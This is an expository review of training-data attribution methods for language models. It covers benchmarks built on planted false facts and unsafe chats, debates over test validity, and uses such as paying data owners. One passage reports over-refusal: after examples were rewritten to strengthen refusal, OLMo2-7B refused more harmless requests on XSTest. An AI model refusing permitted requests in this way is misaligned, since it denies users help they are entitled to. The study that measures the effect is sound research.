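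6. **Check each method against its own target.** On a model small enough to compute exact effects, use a very small intervention and gradually enlarge it. If the scores match at first and then drift, linearisation is the problem. If they never match, the developer should try the exact Hessian, and for a method that follows the training run, a version derived for the optimiser that trained the model.

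7. **Choose by the claim.** If both methods pass, Grad-Dot's list is the one to use for predicting what another step on the post would do, and the influence function's for a small adjustment to the finished model. Neither result establishes what would have happened if the model had never seen the post. For that, the developer needs to train from the original starting point without the post and its copies, on a smaller model if necessary.

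## Tests with planted or isolated training data

When a model is too large to retrain repeatedly, developers can arrange the training data so they know in advance which examples cause a behaviour. They plant documents that teach the model something it couldn't have learned elsewhere, train it once, and check whether an attribution method ranks those documents first. Li and colleagues test methods this way with mislabelled photographs and poisoned examples, and Quirke and colleagues include a set of invented facts in their library for the same purpose.

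Educational testers call this known-groups evidence. If a test measures skill at long division, pupils who have had lessons in it should outscore pupils who haven't. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale of attitudes towards the church, on which church members and people who didn't attend scored differently. A lack of difference would have been a serious problem for the scale. But membership isn't the same as a favourable attitude, so Cronbach and Meehl expected the two groups to overlap, and they warn that too close a match would suggest the scale is partly invalid. In attribution, if a method perfectly separates planted documents from the rest, it may likewise have detected a word that marks them as planted.

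### Early fact tracing

In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and others fine-tuned a language model on facts it didn't already know, then tried to trace its answers to the training examples that stated those facts. *Under the Influence* recounts that BM25 did better than both TracIn and a comparison of embeddings. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reported a similar result for TrackStar, an influence function that compresses gradients and scales them to equal length. In 2025, Ruis and others used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

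Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, repeated the comparison with newer models and methods. They used Akyürek's data, with 5,000 unrelated examples and supporting examples for 285 facts. BM25 ranked 78 to 87 per cent of the supporting examples in its top 50, depending on the model, while no gradient method ranked more than 26 per cent there. They attribute this gap to the test, in which a question and the text that answers it usually share names that a keyword search such as BM25 can match.

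### Planted falsehoods in DATE-LM

To break this overlap, Jiao and colleagues planted false facts. They chose 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada, and replaced one with the other in half of the relevant training examples. One altered example stated that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. The fine-tuned models sometimes extended the error to new questions, for instance by answering that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. An attribution method should trace such an answer to the training examples with the same replacement, most of which share few words with the question.

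A comparison with models trained without the planted examples confirmed that the examples had an effect. Llama-3.1-8B gave the planted answer to 44 per cent of the test questions when trained with the examples and to 2 per cent when trained without them.

The table gives the share of planted examples in each method's top 50, for questions that the model answered with the planted falsehood on all five attempts. It also gives the share of planted answers after removing a method's top ten examples for each entity and retraining the model. A lower share here means that the removal had a larger effect.

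| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, found | Llama-3.2-1B, planted answers left | Llama-3.1-8B, found | Llama-3.1-8B, planted answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Internal representations | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| LESS | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution consistently outperforms the simpler baselines. Grad-Cos does lead, but on the larger model Grad-Dot is behind BM25, and comparing internal representations finds as many planted examples as Grad-Cos. The retraining results separate those last two methods. Removing the examples that Grad-Cos ranked highest almost eliminated the planted answers, while a fifth of them survived the removal based on representations. Two methods can therefore find planted examples equally well and differ greatly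 in whether they find the ones that matter. (The measures also cover different parts of the list, the top 50 and the top ten.)

The results don't include a control in which randomly chosen examples were removed. The questions were selected because the original model consistently gave the planted answer to them, so a retrained model would probably give it less often even if the removed examples had no effect. This affects the size of every drop but not the comparison between methods.

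DATE-LM's other planted test hides fewer than 100 unsafe chat examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Averaged over three sets of unsafe examples, the area under the precision–recall curve on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.70 for LESS and 0.76 for internal representations. When the harmless data included polite refusals of similar requests, these fell to 0.48 and 0.60. WildGuard, a classifier that judges the text itself, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The attribution methods had partly been detecting the kind of request, regardless of whether the reply was unsafe.

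The queries in this test pair a request with an unsafe reply taken from the benchmark. Jiao and colleagues also tried unsafe replies that the smaller model Pythia-1B had written itself. With these replies, the area for LESS fell from 1.000 to 0.002 on one set of examples, below the 0.007 expected by chance. This is worrying because developers usually want to explain what their own model wrote.

In all nine combinations of model and dataset, retraining without the 30 examples chosen by LESS gave a lower rate of unsafe replies than retraining without those chosen by any of three alternative methods. But the retraining results look noisy. In one combination, removing the 30 examples chosen using internal representations raised the rate from 60 to 74 per cent. The published figures average over five rounds of replies, but this doesn't remove the randomness of training.

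### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Pretraining had already taught Llama-3.1-8B many of the true facts that DATE-LM corrupted. In October 2026, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which instead uses facts that no pretraining text could contain. Steven Yu and others fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on two tasks. One teaches invented functions, such as f7, which returns the invented symbol v7 for every number. The other teaches rules for routing objects, such as sending luggage with a red strap to the Birch queue and other luggage to the Cedar queue.

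Each fact appears in up to 50 differently worded documents. The queries use wording that does not appear in these documents, such as "The output of f7(67) is". For the functions, a second version of the training data adds one distractor per document, a line that copies the query's wording but names another function.

If N documents state a fact, the benchmark measures the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top N. The table gives averages over different values of N, for 50 facts.

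| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| EK-FAC, modified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Grad-Dot, modified | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.35 at most |

Among the standard gradient methods, a version of TRAK with unusually little compression scored highest on the functions, at 0.76, but it found nothing when the distractors were present. The task is easy for BM25 because each function has a unique name and each rule uses its own set of words.

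Yu and colleagues made these modifications after looking at the scores of individual word-pieces. Each word-piece's loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p, as in TRAK, but here p is the probability of that word-piece. If the model has memorised the answer in a planted document and gives it a probability of 0.99, this factor shrinks the answer's gradient a hundredfold, and less predictable words dominate the document's score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using the gradient of the log-odds, and they averaged only the ten highest word-piece scores in each document.

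The factor is appropriate if the target is the effect of one more training step, because another step on a memorised answer would barely change the model. Removing it gives credit to text the model may have learned from earlier, when p was still low. Yu and colleagues found these changes on their own benchmark, so its results can't show that the changes work elsewhere. To test this, they returned to Akyürek's data, removed each method's top-ranked examples and retrained with eight seeds. When they removed the most examples, using the log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK. Using both changes increased it from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC and from 7 to 23 per cent for Grad-Dot.

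The benchmark's results on repetition are harder to interpret. TRAK's recall on the functions fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50, and the paper attributes such declines to redundancy. But every model trained for about the same number of steps, or twice as many with distractors, so the models with one document per fact trained on each document 200 times, and those with 50 trained on each only four times. The decline could therefore come from having more documents per fact or from repeating each document fewer times.

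Fine-tuning also damaged the models. Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.5 per cent on a general knowledge test before fine-tuning, and the three fine-tuned models tested scored between 20 and 34 per cent. Attribution may work differently on a model that learns a fact incidentally during pretraining.

### Isolating grammar and facts in pretraining

*Under the Influence*, by Johannes Sindlinger and others, appeared in November 2026 and applies the idea to pretraining. The researchers chose a property already in the training text rather than planting one, removed every sentence they could find with that property, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on the full text gets a query right, they treat the removed sentences as the source of that ability and check whether influence scores identify them.

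They tested four grammatical properties, each with pairs of sentences of which one is correct:

- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself");
- words such as "anymore" that need a negative or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore");
- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars");
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?").

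The researchers trained models with GPT-2's design from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (word-pieces) from Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, they also used a 4.8-billion-token copy of Wikipedia. They tested only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences, and counted a fact as learned if the right answer ranked first in three different phrasings. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence with both entities. They also removed sentences with only one of them if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

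The table shows the effect of removal on the largest models. The last two columns count the queries on which exactly one model of the pair was right.

| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, property removed | Only the full model right | Only the filtered model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| "Anymore" and similar | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
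| Questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

The study tested attribution on the queries that only the full model answered correctly. Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because the two models read their data in different orders and the study used a single seed. On Wikipedia, only the full model got 261 facts right, and only the filtered model got another 158 right. If removal had no effect, these counts should be about equal, so the 158 reversals suggest that more than half of the 261 facts may have changed for some reason other than losing their own evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues offer another explanation for the reversals, which is that removing sentences about Warsaw also removes a competing answer, so the filtered model can correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital.

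At 68 million tokens, the evidence for reflexives disappears. The full model alone was right on 276 pairs, and the filtered model alone on 312.

The researchers scored about five million sentences for each setting with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, all using compressed gradients of equal length. The main ranking uses the score for the correct sentence minus the score for its incorrect twin. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the table gives the percentage of top-ten sentences that had the property.

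| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 77 | 78 | 86 |
| "Anymore" and similar | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| Questions | 37 | 15 | 50 |
| Reflexives | 12 | 20 | 30 |

K-FAC was best on all four. TrackStar was slightly ahead on facts, but no method exceeded 35 per cent on Common Corpus or 26 per cent on Wikipedia. Those rates are still far above chance. If 50 of five million sentences mention both entities, picking a sentence at random would find one of them 0.001 per cent of the time.

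In the latest comparison of text search and attribution, BM25 scored 100 per cent on reflexives, did about as well as K-FAC on questions, and scored lower than the best influence method on the other tests. These results depend heavily on the design of each test. The filter for reflexives was itself a list of words, so a search for "himself" was almost certain to succeed. On facts, BM25 is at a disadvantage because the test subtracts the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France". This cancels the word "Paris", so BM25 can't distinguish sentences about both Paris and France from sentences about France alone. BM25 improved substantially when the ranking used only the correct sentence. Developers would normally have to rank that way too, since they rarely have an incorrect version of the sentence for comparison.

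Errors in the filters also limit the scores. In a hand-checked sample, 38 per cent of the sentences that the question filter selected didn't have the property, and the filter missed 38 per cent of those that did. A method could therefore lose points on questions even when its attributions were correct.

### What the other influential sentences were

Most of the high-ranking sentences without the target property were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a typical case would be "The boy hurt his knee", where "his" also refers to the boy. For "anymore", some sentences contained only a negation.

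For facts on Wikipedia, 19 per cent of the texts in K-FAC's top ten mentioned both entities and 66 per cent mentioned only one. About a fifth were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues say this is because gradients are scaled to equal norm, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A smaller share stated the same relation for some other entity, or contained a phrase such as "capital of" but neither entity.

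Some of these apparent misses may be correct. The scoring counts a sentence as a hit only if it mentions both entities, but the filtering also removed many sentences that mention only one. Removing either kind of sentence could have caused the model to lose a fact.

Conversely, some of the hits may reflect shared words. For the largest model, 96 per cent of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found contained the same reflexive as the query. For reflexives and questions, K-FAC also recovered the property almost as well on queries that didn't meet the study's test for learning as on those that did. A measure of influence should do clearly better on queries whose answers depend on the removed sentences.

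### From a planted document to a cause

Suppose 50 documents state what an invented function returns, and the model learned it from the first five it read. The group as a whole is responsible, since a model trained without any of the 50 couldn't answer. But a method that correctly scored the other 45 near zero would reliably rank only five planted documents at the top, so it would score about 0.1 out of 1 on the benchmark. Tests of this kind establish the influence of a group of documents, but provide little evidence of how that influence is divided among them.

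Text outside the group may also be enough for a model to learn the behavior. *Under the Influence* describes work by Misra and Mahowald, who removed a rare construction (as in "a beautiful five days") from a training corpus. Their models still learned to handle it from related constructions. Other studies have found that models recall some facts whose entities never appear together in the training text.

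The opposite error is to assume that everything outside the group is irrelevant. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, the distractor for f7 might be "The output of g7(42) is v7". It names the wrong function but has the same answer and format as the query about f7, so training on it may well make the model more likely to answer that query with v7. The benchmark counts a method as failing if it ranks this distractor first, even though the method may have measured influence correctly. Retraining without the distractors would show whether it did.

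Dai and others ran a similar check on grammar, which Sindlinger and colleagues also describe. For 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the most influential sentences that their filters had not matched. This lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences did, so at least some of this indirect evidence had a real effect.

A document that states a fact may not be where the model learned it. Llama-3.1-8B could answer 86 per cent of DATE-LM's test questions correctly without training on the relevant examples. If someone then fine-tunes it on a page that states one of those answers, the page supports the answer, but the model had already learned it in pretraining.

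### Finding influence and finding support

Defenders of attribution reply that a method that loses to BM25 at finding supporting text may still trace influence well. The results of Jiao and colleagues on Akyürek's data support them. On Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 placed 87 per cent of the supporting examples in its top 50, and LESS placed only 4 per cent. Yet when the model was retrained without BM25's top ten examples, it still answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 29 per cent when it was retrained without LESS's top ten. The examples LESS chose apparently influenced its answers more, although few of them stated the facts.

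The reply is sound, but anyone who uses it to excuse poor results on a retrieval test can't then cite good results on such a test as proof of influence. Keyword search may be the best tool for a reader who wants to check the year a bridge opened, since that reader needs a page that states the year. A developer who wants to know why the model gave the wrong year needs evidence from retraining, which the tests provide to different degrees.

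| Test | Reason to think the known examples are the source | Retraining without a method's top-ranked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early fact tracing | They state the fact | Yes, in later studies |
| DATE-LM, false facts | Models trained without them rarely give the planted answer | Yes |
| Controlled Attribution Benchmark | The facts are invented | Only on the early fact-tracing data |
| *Under the Influence* | A paired model trained without them gets the query wrong | No |

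The paired models confirm that a group of examples had an effect. Researchers can test whether an attribution method finds such examples by removing the ones it scores highest. Quirke and colleagues did this with MAGIC when they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on biosecurity text and scored every token. Filtering out the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 per cent.

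The developer investigating the bridge could combine these designs in a small fine-tuning run. Several posts would give the opening year of an invented bridge, and others would mention the bridge without the year. The developer would train with and without the posts that give the year, using several seeds, to confirm that those posts taught the model the year. The developer would then retrain without the attribution method's top choices, without the top results of a keyword search for the bridge's name, and without a random selection of posts. Comparing these runs would show whether the attribution method improves on the keyword search.

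## Uses of the scores and their consequences

Experiments with planted documents can show that a method finds the text behind a behaviour, but a company needs further reasons to delete that text, blame its author or pay its owner. People who build educational tests have argued for decades about whether a score's validity includes the effects of decisions based on it.

### The dispute over consequences

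In 1972, a California court stopped schools from using IQ tests to place black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". The school district had claimed that children who scored below 75 would be better off there than in regular classes. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, uses the case to argue that the effects of using a test bear on its validity. The test may have measured intelligence well enough for other purposes, but it wasn't valid for deciding which children could benefit from regular teaching. Shepard adds that judges and parents take "valid" to mean adequate for its purpose, so experts who used the word more narrowly would mislead them. Messick also counts effects, including unintended ones, as evidence.

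Others want to keep the consequences of using scores separate from validity. In a 1997 paper, Popham called tying social consequences to validity a mistake and predicted that the combination would be "septic". Popham (2008), in *A Misunderstood Grail*, defines validity as the accuracy of an inference from a score to what the test taker knows. Inferring the quality of teachers from their pupils' scores is a second step, which needs its own evidence. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017) likewise separate the ethical question of when to use test scores from what makes a test valid. On their causal definition, a test can be both valid and biased.

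Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*, point out that nobody denies the need to evaluate the effects of testing. The dispute is over whether the word "validity" should cover those effects, and both usages carry a risk. People may take good measurement as permission to use the scores if validity excludes effects, or take a bad decision as proof of bad measurement if it includes them.

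Messick himself took a middle position. A harmful effect doesn't by itself make a use invalid, but it counts against validity when a flaw in the measurement causes it. If the measurement is accurate, the harm is a policy problem.

Suppose a company pays news publishers according to scores that estimate their leave-one-out effects, and a small local paper earns almost nothing. If that is because other sites carry the same stories, the paper's score may be accurate, and its objection is to a contract that ties payment to leave-one-out effects. The paper could object to the scores themselves if another publisher's badly scanned pages had such large gradients that they ranked first for unrelated queries, even though retraining without them hardly changed the model's answers to those queries.

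### Finding bad labels

Someone who uses the scores to look for labelling errors needs the wrong labels to rank near the top. If 1,000 of 50,000 images have wrong labels, a person who checks 2,000 random images will find about 40 errors. If a ranking puts 600 of the errors in its top 2,000, a person who checks those images instead will find all 600. The size of the scores doesn't matter, and a false alarm takes only a few seconds to check.

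A researcher can easily test this use by corrupting some labels on purpose and counting how many the method finds, as Li and colleagues did with photographs. But errors planted at random may be easier to find than real ones. If annotators call every husky a wolf, the mislabelled images all train the model toward the same error, so removing any one of them changes little. A better test would use errors that a second annotator found in real data, and would compare the method with a ranking by plain loss, which takes much less computation.

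Mistakes do more harm when software deletes the examples ranked most harmful without a human check. For example, in a collection of speech recordings, those from the few speakers of a regional dialect might rank as harmful because the model handles the dialect badly. Deleting them would make the next model worse for those speakers. That harm would count against the validity of the scores as a guide to wrong labels, because it results from the scores reflecting rarity as well as error.

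### Choosing training data

A developer who uses the scores to select training data relies on a different claim, that the selected documents will produce a better model than documents chosen by a method that takes less computation. A ranking may again be enough, because the developer only has to decide which documents to include. But the documents it ranks highest have to be useful as a set, and Heo and colleagues found that the highest-scoring examples can make a worse training set than random ones. A bad choice wastes computation, but the developer can usually discover it by testing the model before release.

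In the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues propose judging attribution by how much it helps with decisions about pretraining. They argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it, because a document that taught the model something may add little once the model has learned it. Developers should instead look for a property that the influential documents share, turn it into a rule for choosing text, and test the rule on a new corpus. They would compare the rule with selection methods that need less computation, such as a quality classifier, giving each the same total computation and counting what the attribution used. They report no experiments of their own and accept that their position fails if such rules don't outperform the other methods.

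They also separate five questions that people tend to run together:

| Question | Evidence needed | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Scores for a stated target quantity | Whether the same data will help in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | A reading of the documents that compares rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern that readers notice |
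| Does the pattern predict new cases? | Predictions checked on fresh evidence | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would help elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account that links data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

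In a 2025 study, Coalson and others used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of documents cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33 per cent but worsened perplexity by 21 per cent. The document scores reflected common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. When they corrected for this and penalised small groups of tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters.

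This is good evidence that the corrected scores are useful for that corpus. As Matlin and colleagues note, it doesn't show whether the rule works on other text, or whether it beats a low-compute token classifier when the compute used by EK-FAC is taken into account.

A score can be useful without measuring influence. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) considers computing scores from a randomly initialised model, or from a pretrained one before fine-tuning. It argues that these scores may work in practice because gradients from such a model can still point in directions that lower the loss. If the scores do work, they predict which data help without using anything the finished model learned. Like BM25 scores, they could then be good predictors without measuring influence on that model.

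A document may have taught a model an important skill and still be useless in the next stage of training, so its attribution score may be right even if the document doesn't improve later training. Improvement in later training is therefore a sensible test of a method for selecting training data, but a poor test of whether the scores measure influence.

### Rewriting examples instead of reweighting them

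Developers can also rewrite an example to change what a model learns from it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with the more common methods of deleting or upweighting examples. They studied abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in four language models with one to seven billion parameters.

They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their predicted effect on the probability of abstaining replies to 300 questions, then took the top and bottom 2.5 per cent. In separate runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the responses. Each run started from the same base model and used the same data order, and random examples served as a control.

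Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Other weights didn't help. Replacing the responses with abstentions had a much larger effect. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Rewritten: predicted to strengthen abstention | Rewritten: predicted to weaken abstention |
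|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the responses to encourage answering had the opposite effect. On the smallest model, Luo and colleagues also selected examples with TRAK, gradient products and plain loss, but selecting with influence functions produced the largest lasting changes.

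These results support using the scores to find examples worth rewriting, but count against using them to predict the effects of deleting or doubling examples. The scores predicted those effects badly, although deletion and doubling come closest to the small change in weight that an influence function assumes. Part of the failure may come from the behaviour measure, because the probability of 300 sample replies isn't the same as a tendency to abstain. Rewriting gives an example a new gradient, so its success doesn't confirm the original prediction, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish an example's local influence from its "intervention leverage", the change a developer can produce by editing it. The ranking's success at finding examples to edit doesn't show that the original responses caused the model's behaviour.

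A second experiment, on refusing unsafe requests, had a similar pattern and a side effect. OLMo2-7B's score on one test of harmful requests rose from 0.79 to 0.88 when the rewritten examples were those that the attribution scores predicted would strengthen refusal, but only to 0.80 when they were random. Rewriting the selected examples also lowered the model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.52 to 0.25. Choosing examples by influence made little difference when the new responses encouraged compliance. The score on harmful requests then fell to 0.33 with the selected examples and 0.35 with random ones.

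### Explaining a harmful output

Suppose a company's model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and a page from a health forum has the highest attribution score. If the company uses the score only to decide which documents to read first, a wrong score wastes a few minutes. To say that the page caused the answer, the company needs to know how large the page's effect on the answer was.

Suppose a company's model recommends a dangerous dose, and one page in the training data has a high attribution score for that recommendation. If the model recommends the dose 30 per cent of the time when trained with the page and 28 per cent when trained without it, deleting the page and announcing a fix would leave patients at almost the same risk. The announcement could also end the search for the real cause, and that may be worse than the wasted effort. A low score can also do harm if it leads the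 company to rule out a page whose copies together taught the model the dose.

The best evidence again comes from retraining without the page and its copies. If the company can do this only in a smaller fine-tuning run, it should present the page as a lead to investigate.

Blaming the forum requires one of Popham's second-step inferences. Even an accurate score doesn't show that the author was careless, since the page might have quoted the dose to warn against it. A high score also doesn't prove that a document contains anything harmful, since harmless documents scored high in the toxicity study.

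### Paying and crediting data owners

Paying data owners in proportion to their scores requires more than a correct ranking. Suppose three owners share $1,000, and two methods rank them identically. One method gives scores of 5, 3 and 2, so the top owner receives $500. The other gives 90, 9 and 1, so the same owner receives $900.

| Owner | Paid by the first method | Paid by the second method |
|---|---|---|
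| A | $500 | $900 |
| B | $300 | $90 |
| C | $200 | $10 |

The rank correlation between the methods is 1, but C earns twenty times as much under the first. A constant error also matters, since adding 10 to each of the first method's scores would change the payments to $375, $325 and $300.

In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that some attribution methods for music-generating models ranked creators similarly but gave scores that differed by orders of magnitude. They trained one model on recordings from 22 catalogues and another on melodies and harmonies from 100. As the standard of comparison, they left out one creator's whole catalogue at a time, which measures the influence of each creator, the person who gets paid.

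For each creator, they measure how informative the scores are by

$$\mathcal I=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a,a)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)},$$

where $\hat a$ is the measured contribution and $a$ the true one. This is the slope of the best straight line for predicting the true contribution from the score. In their payment rule, the creator receives a fixed fee plus a share $\mathcal I/\alpha$ of the revenue that the scores attribute to the catalogue, with the share limited to between 0 and 1. The number α describes how much the creator dislikes an unsteady income. With α at 2, a slope of 0.8 gives a royalty of 40 per cent, and a slope of 0.2 gives 10 per cent.

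In the experiment with recordings, the scores were so noisy that the rule recommended fixed fees for nearly all creators. The slope was negative for 6 of the 22 creators under EK-FAC and for 3 under D-TRAK, another gradient method. For those creators, a higher score tended to mean a smaller true contribution, so a royalty would have paid them more when they contributed less.

Better scores alone wouldn't lead platforms to pay royalties. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their model, a platform that cares only about profit should always offer a fixed fee, even if attribution is perfect, because royalties make a creator's income less steady and the platform has to pay extra to compensate. The case for royalties depends on someone, such as a regulator, wanting payments to follow contributions.

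Some proposals pay the same amount for each of the highest-scoring examples, such as the top 1,000, regardless of the size of their scores. This makes payments less sensitive to extreme scores, but it means paying the same for two examples in the top 1,000 even when one mattered ten times as much as the other. The cut-off also has to be fair, because the example ranked 1,001st brings no payment.

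Fairness between owners also requires that errors don't favour one kind of work. Random errors may even out over many payments. But if a method overrates documents in a certain format, it will underpay the owners of other documents every month. When two agencies publish the same story, a leave-one-out contract may pay neither, while a contract based on Shapley values would split the credit. Measurement can't determine which of these results is fair.

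Attribution scores can be less precise when they are used only to credit sources, not to pay them, but a wrong credit can still do harm. Readers may assume that a named source supports the answer when it only influenced the wording.

### When scores set rewards

Shepard mentions a large body of research on high-stakes tests. Schools shift teaching time to the tested subjects and have pupils practise the test format, which inflates the scores. Data owners would have a similar incentive if attribution scores determined their income. An owner who supplies text that teaches the model more has earned a higher score, but a score is inflated if it rises without a matching rise in influence.

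*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) studies systems in which several participants train a shared model while keeping their own data private. One participant was able to raise its measured contribution substantially while the model's overall accuracy stayed nearly the same. The honest participants' scores also changed relative to one another, so one participant inflating its score could change what everyone else earns.

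The company that pays has the opposite incentive. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) showed in *FU-AUTHOR* that a developer could reduce authors' payments while the model continued to write in their style. This worked against both attribution methods they tested, though much better against one. The model got worse at predicting the authors' text, so it may have lost some of the value of their work. The main experiments used a small model and only 20 books, but they show that even an independent auditor with the authentic data and the real model can get misleading scores.

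These results count against the validity of the scores for payment, because the false payments come from the measurement itself. They also limit the value of earlier evidence, because a method whose scores matched the effects of retraining when nobody had a reason to manipulate them may not do so after payments begin. A payer could check by choosing some owners at random each year, retraining a smaller model without their work, and testing whether the scores still correlate with the measured effects.

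### What a published score should disclose

Anyone who publishes an attribution score should report its full specification, the sign convention, the set of documents scored, the method's settings and the variation between repeated runs. Matlin and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of signs, sizes and ranks separately, because a high rank correlation is possible even when signs are reversed or effects are close to zero. They also suggest checking how much the results change with the query's wording and the choice of checkpoint.

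Each use calls for some further information:

| Use | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Finding bad labels | The share of real errors among the examples checked; the result of ranking by loss; whether the list flags some groups of people more than others; whether a person reviews each deletion |
| Choosing training data | Results against random selection and a cheap selector at equal total cost; effects on other abilities and on safety; the corpus and model size tested |
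| Explaining a harmful output | How often the output occurs with and without the document and its copies; the number of runs; whether the evidence comes from the model itself or a smaller one |
| Paying or crediting owners | The error in the size of the scores for each kind of owner; how often signs are wrong; the rules for duplicates and negative scores; who computed the scores; how owners can challenge them; the results of checks for manipulation |

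A payer may want to keep the method secret so that nobody can manipulate it. The experiments by Keating and colleagues suggest that secrecy does little to protect owners from the developer, who could manipulate the method without knowing what it was or seeing any scores. Secrecy would also prevent owners from checking their payments.
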